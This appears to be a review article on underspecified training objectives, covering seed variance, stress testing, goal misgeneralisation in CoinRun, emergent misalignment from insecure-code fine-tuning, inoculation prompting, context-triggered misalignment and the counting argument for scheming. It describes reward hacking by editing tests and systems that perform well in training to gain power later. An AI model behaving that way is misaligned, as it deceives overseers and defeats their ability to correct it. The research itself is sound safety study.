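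The variation also affects safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about 1 billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds after the same fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report, so a small gain from a new method may be due only to a lucky run.

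### More varied data

The most direct remedy is to add examples that distinguish the wanted behaviour from the alternatives, just as a third point would determine the parabola. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, most copies of the smaller model failed to learn the multiple-choice format when such questions made up 5% of the data, and at 10% some learned it and others didn't. Above 20%, all 80 copies learned it, so the seed no longer affected that ability.

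Murray and colleagues tested this remedy on a shortcut. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples taught it to reject false premises in questions about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod, because the question had the same form. After retraining with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about true inventions, the model denied true facts less often and still rejected over 90% of the false premises.

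Data of this kind settle only the choices someone has noticed. After fixing the questions about inventions, a developer still has to find the link between "elucidate" and code. Such links can be hard to find in a large dataset, and Tülu 3's post-training data contain about 940,000 examples. Larger datasets help if they break these links, but more X-rays from the same hospitals would show the same drains.

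### Stress tests

Developers can use stress tests to find problems before users do and to choose between models with equal scores. Testing on HANS would have separated the better BERT copies from the worst with little effort. But developers can't gain an ability by choosing among models that all lack it. The best of the 100 copies got 66% of the swapped sentences right, but none got more than 4% of the passives right.

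Designing these tests by hand requires someone to guess what might go wrong. Murray and colleagues automated part of the work with a tool called SURF. It starts with a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It then combines features into prompts, scores the model's replies, and uses the features of the worst cases to write new prompts. SURF found failures in every model they tested. For unwarranted contradiction, 52% of the final prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the failure, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. SURF searches for bad cases, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users would see the problem. But most of the failures still occurred after the prompts were reworded, which suggests that they didn't depend on one exact phrase.

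SURF still needs a description of the failure to look for. If it finds no failures, that result covers only the prompts the search reached. If developers keep choosing models by the same stress test, they end up selecting partly for passing that test, and they need a new one to check the result.

### Ensembles that expose disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models that all answer the same question. If equally good models in an ensemble disagree about a person, an organisation can send the case to a human instead of letting one model decide. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small ensemble could closely match the amount of disagreement among roughly 2 million decision trees. The ensemble had to be diverse, with differences in the training data as well as in the parameters, so changing only the random seed may miss some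 of the disagreement.

When models disagree on a case, the answer is uncertain, but they can also all agree on a wrong answer. On the standard test, the 100 BERT copies were all right or all wrong on 7,052 examples, and all wrong on 526 of those. A majority vote keeps the result from depending on a single seed, but it can also override the better models. The copies got only 19% of the swapped sentences right on average, so a vote would probably get nearly all of them wrong.

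Using different language models instead of copies of one may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. As models improve, an ensemble may therefore become less useful for warning of errors.

### Added constraints

A developer can also build a requirement into training or the choice of model. For example, a developer could require a kidney model's prediction to stay the same when only the time of day in a record changes. This rules out models that fail the requirement, whatever their test scores. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggest architectures with stronger built-in preferences, so that fewer solutions are equally attractive. The experiments with Muon and SGD show that such preferences can change what a network learns from the same data, and that the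 better choice depends on the task.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes another kind of constraint, which acts on the models' disagreements. Its methods find regions where two models differ substantially and adjust their predictions to bring them closer, sometimes slightly reducing accuracy. This makes decisions more consistent, but the two models can still end up agreeing on a wrong answer if the data used for the correction share the original flaw.

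*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* cites work by Long and colleagues, who showed that constraining a model to treat groups equally on average can increase the number of alternative models that meet the constraint but disagree about particular people. Each group is then treated more fairly overall, but the decision about any one member depends more on which model the organisation happened to choose.

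## What does an underspecified objective leave open about a system's goals?

A classifier that learns the wrong rule mislabels some inputs, but a system that takes actions can learn the wrong rule and still carry it out very well.

In reward hacking, the system scores well on the stated objective by doing something its designers didn't want. For example, a programming model that earns a reward whenever the tests pass may edit the tests. The objective is at fault, and people can find the problem during training if they check the model's behaviour as well as its score. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective may be correct. The system behaves as intended throughout training, but it has learned a different rule that produces the same behaviour there, so the difference appears only in new situations.

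### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

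Even an agent that ignores the coin often touches it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in training, so the reward doesn't favour either one. But Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure in agents trained with several random seeds. The agents evidently shared a bias towards going right, so comparing seeds would not have revealed the problem. The researchers expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it involves simpler features than the real objective or provides more frequent feedback.

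Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Another game needed more variation, as a mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

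Sometimes it isn't clear which rule is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was equally compatible with seeking yellow objects and seeking lines.

Speaking of the agent's goal as a single thing can also be misleading. The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

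### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

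Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the study's two controls in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

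The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, while good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also produced it, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. The researchers suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model may already represent it.

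### Why does the model learn the broad change?

A model trained on insecure code could fit that data by changing only how it writes code. In 2026, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why this doesn't happen. They compared the efficiency and stability of this narrow solution with those of a broad one, which also changes the model's behavior outside coding, and concluded that the broad solution is much easier to reach.

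A model with two weights shows how a broad change in behavior can require smaller weights than a narrow one. Suppose the model's tendency to give bad medical advice is 3s + m, where s affects all subjects and m affects only medicine. Its tendency to give bad advice on other subjects is 3s. Training on bad medical advice requires 3s + m = 1. The narrow solution is s = 0 and m = 1, with a squared norm of 1. But gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest-norm solution, s = 0.3 and m = 0.1, with a squared norm of 0.1. The model's tendency to give bad advice on every other subject is then 0.9. Adding examples of good advice on other subjects would force s to zero.

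This depends on the factor of 3, which stands for a strong feature that many subjects share. Researchers disagree about whether real models have such a feature.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning schedules for fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. None clearly improved its answers to other questions without raising the training loss. But all the runs may have ended at similar solutions, so this doesn't prove that a solution limited to financial advice can't be found. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only the last three layers can preserve what a model learns in the training domain without spreading the bad behaviour to other domains. When all layers are trained, the rate of misalignment in another domain rises predictably with the rate in the training domain, and the relationship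 is similar across model families and sizes.

Some evidence supports a shared feature. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a direction they called a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activity caused misalignment, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. Nadaf looked for such a structure in a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful fine-tuning. A few directions in the model's activity distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one, and they were similar across four subjects. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't separate learning that behaviour from learning broader misalignment.

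Nadaf also tested whether the broad change is easy because the loss is flat in that direction. Flatness wasn't the explanation, since the loss curved about seven times as sharply in related directions in weight space as in random ones.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a question was more likely to get a malicious answer if the original model represented it similarly to the training prompts. The rank correlation between a question's distance from those prompts and the maliciousness of the answer averaged −0.73. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half. The direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical advice and on financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), but not in models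 trained on medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04). They reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. In the two-weight example, their results would mean replacing s with several weights, each shared by prompts of a similar kind.

The effect also varies a lot. Nadaf's model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, so the original control failed there. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found large differences in susceptibility across eight models and thirteen datasets, with no clear relation to model size. Recovery is also hard to measure. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found a very quick recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in response length.

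### An instruction that changes the lesson

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed what a model learned without changing any of the answers it trained on. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but stopped writing in all capitals.

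Their explanation is that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training has less error to remove by changing the model's general habits. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly prevented most of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, although the model still learned to write such code. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention flaws in the code had no such effect. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) points out that if little of what the model learns under the instruction carries over when the instruction is gone, the useful habits will be lost as well.

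*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the method on reward hacking. Models that learned to hack also became more misaligned in other tests, so a failure that is visible in training can lead to others that aren't. Instructions presenting the hacks as acceptable prevented most of this wider misalignment. Training a model beforehand on synthetic documents did not protect it, even though the model came to agree consistently that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour.

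Such remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. The helpful examples showed the model how to behave in ordinary conversation but left open how it should answer a general question that looked like a programming task. Training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code worked better, reducing the rate with the Python format to 0.41%.

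Inoculated models had the same weakness. Those trained with the "evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

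### The counting argument for scheming

None of the failures so far requires a system to plan ahead. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers systems that plan ahead and perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if people use standard methods to train an advanced system that pursues goals and understands how it is being trained.

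Much of his concern comes from a counting argument. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. A system that collects them for their own sake needs a fairly specific goal. But a system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run may also collect coins, so that people don't change its goal before it can act on it. So may a system that wants staples or almost anything else. Far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so, other things being equal, we should expect a schemer.

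Carlsmith doubts the strict version of this argument, which treats all these systems as equally likely. Factories make cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every honest system, 100 training steps that each halved the options could offset that ratio. He relies more on a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless there is a strong reason to expect something else.

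Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits those 992 can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so almost all such functions are wrong on nearly all the other pairs, yet the network learned to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting can't predict what training will produce unless every option is equally likely, and they apply this to the looser version of the argument too. They put the probability that scheming arises on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

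They also doubt that a network stores its goal separately from the rest of its behaviour. If a goal is only a convenient description of what a system does, training does not select one from a list of possible goals. The CoinRun agent gives this doubt some support, because its actor and critic seemed to aim at different things.

### Which things should we count?

In the discussion of the essay, Evan Hubinger and others answered that one should count weight settings or programs instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more weight settings, so counting weight settings predicts that networks will generalise. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, random weight settings that fitted the training images did far better on new images than random functions would, which supports the distinction. The addition example therefore refutes the argument from counting functions but not the one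 from counting weight settings.

Steven Byrnes argued that the better count can still favour schemers. The weights of an honest system must specify a particular goal, while a schemer can have whatever goal happens to arise, which leaves more of its weights free. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify, and scheming leaves those bits free but needs c extra bits for planning and deception. All else equal, schemers then take up 2^(30−c) times as much volume as honest systems. With c = 20 they take up about 1,000 times as much, and with c = 40 about a thousandth as much.

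Nobody knows either number. Byrnes expects a powerful AI to be able to plan and deceive anyway, which would make c small. Carlsmith thinks the saving from a simpler goal may be small too. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 complex concepts, a concept such as honesty takes about a million weights. A schemer would also need that concept to appear honest, so it would save only the weights needed to turn the concept into a goal. Carlsmith also guesses that the extra reasoning involved in scheming would outweigh what the simpler goal saves.

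Another participant pointed to CoinRun, where a few levels with a randomly placed coin were enough to teach the agent to go for the coin, even though countless strange rules also fit those levels. Byrnes replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme. A system that can scheme could do well on every training level whatever its goal, so adding more varied levels wouldn't necessarily rule out the wrong goals.

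### Does the evidence on simplicity and volume favour either side?

Experiments on volume show that training doesn't choose evenly among functions, which supports Belrose and Pope against the strict counting argument. But the guarantees for random weight settings only limit errors on inputs like the training data, so they don't rule out a system that misbehaves only in situations that never came up in training. The CoinRun agent, for example, did well on new levels as long as the coin was at the end.

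A bias towards simple functions could support either side, depending on what counts as simple. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor has a simplicity bias under some measure of description length, so the claim that networks prefer simplicity means little unless it specifies the measure. Mingard and colleagues specified one but applied it to the outputs of small networks, and no comparable measurement exists for the goals of a system that plans.

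*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a shortcut which satisfies the training data may need fewer effective parameters than the values people intended. This would favour a wrong rule, though not necessarily scheming. *Patterning* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a method which weighs solutions by both fit and volume can favour a simpler policy over one that earns more reward. Penalising the wrong behaviour during training may therefore not be enough to prevent it. But the result only shows that this can happen, and gradient descent doesn't choose solutions in proportion to their volume.

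Belrose and Pope expect simplicity bias to work against scheming, because networks favour functions that change slowly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. The experiments on conditional misalignment weaken this argument, because a request for a particular format was enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour drastically. However, the model's training data had contained examples of both kinds of behaviour, and it had no long-term plan.

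Measuring the volume directly would be difficult even in a small model. A successful schemer and an honest system behave alike in training, so a method like Scherlis and Belrose's, which compares networks by their behaviour, would count them together if it used training inputs. To tell them apart, researchers would need inputs on which they behave differently, or a way to recognise scheming from a network's internal activity.
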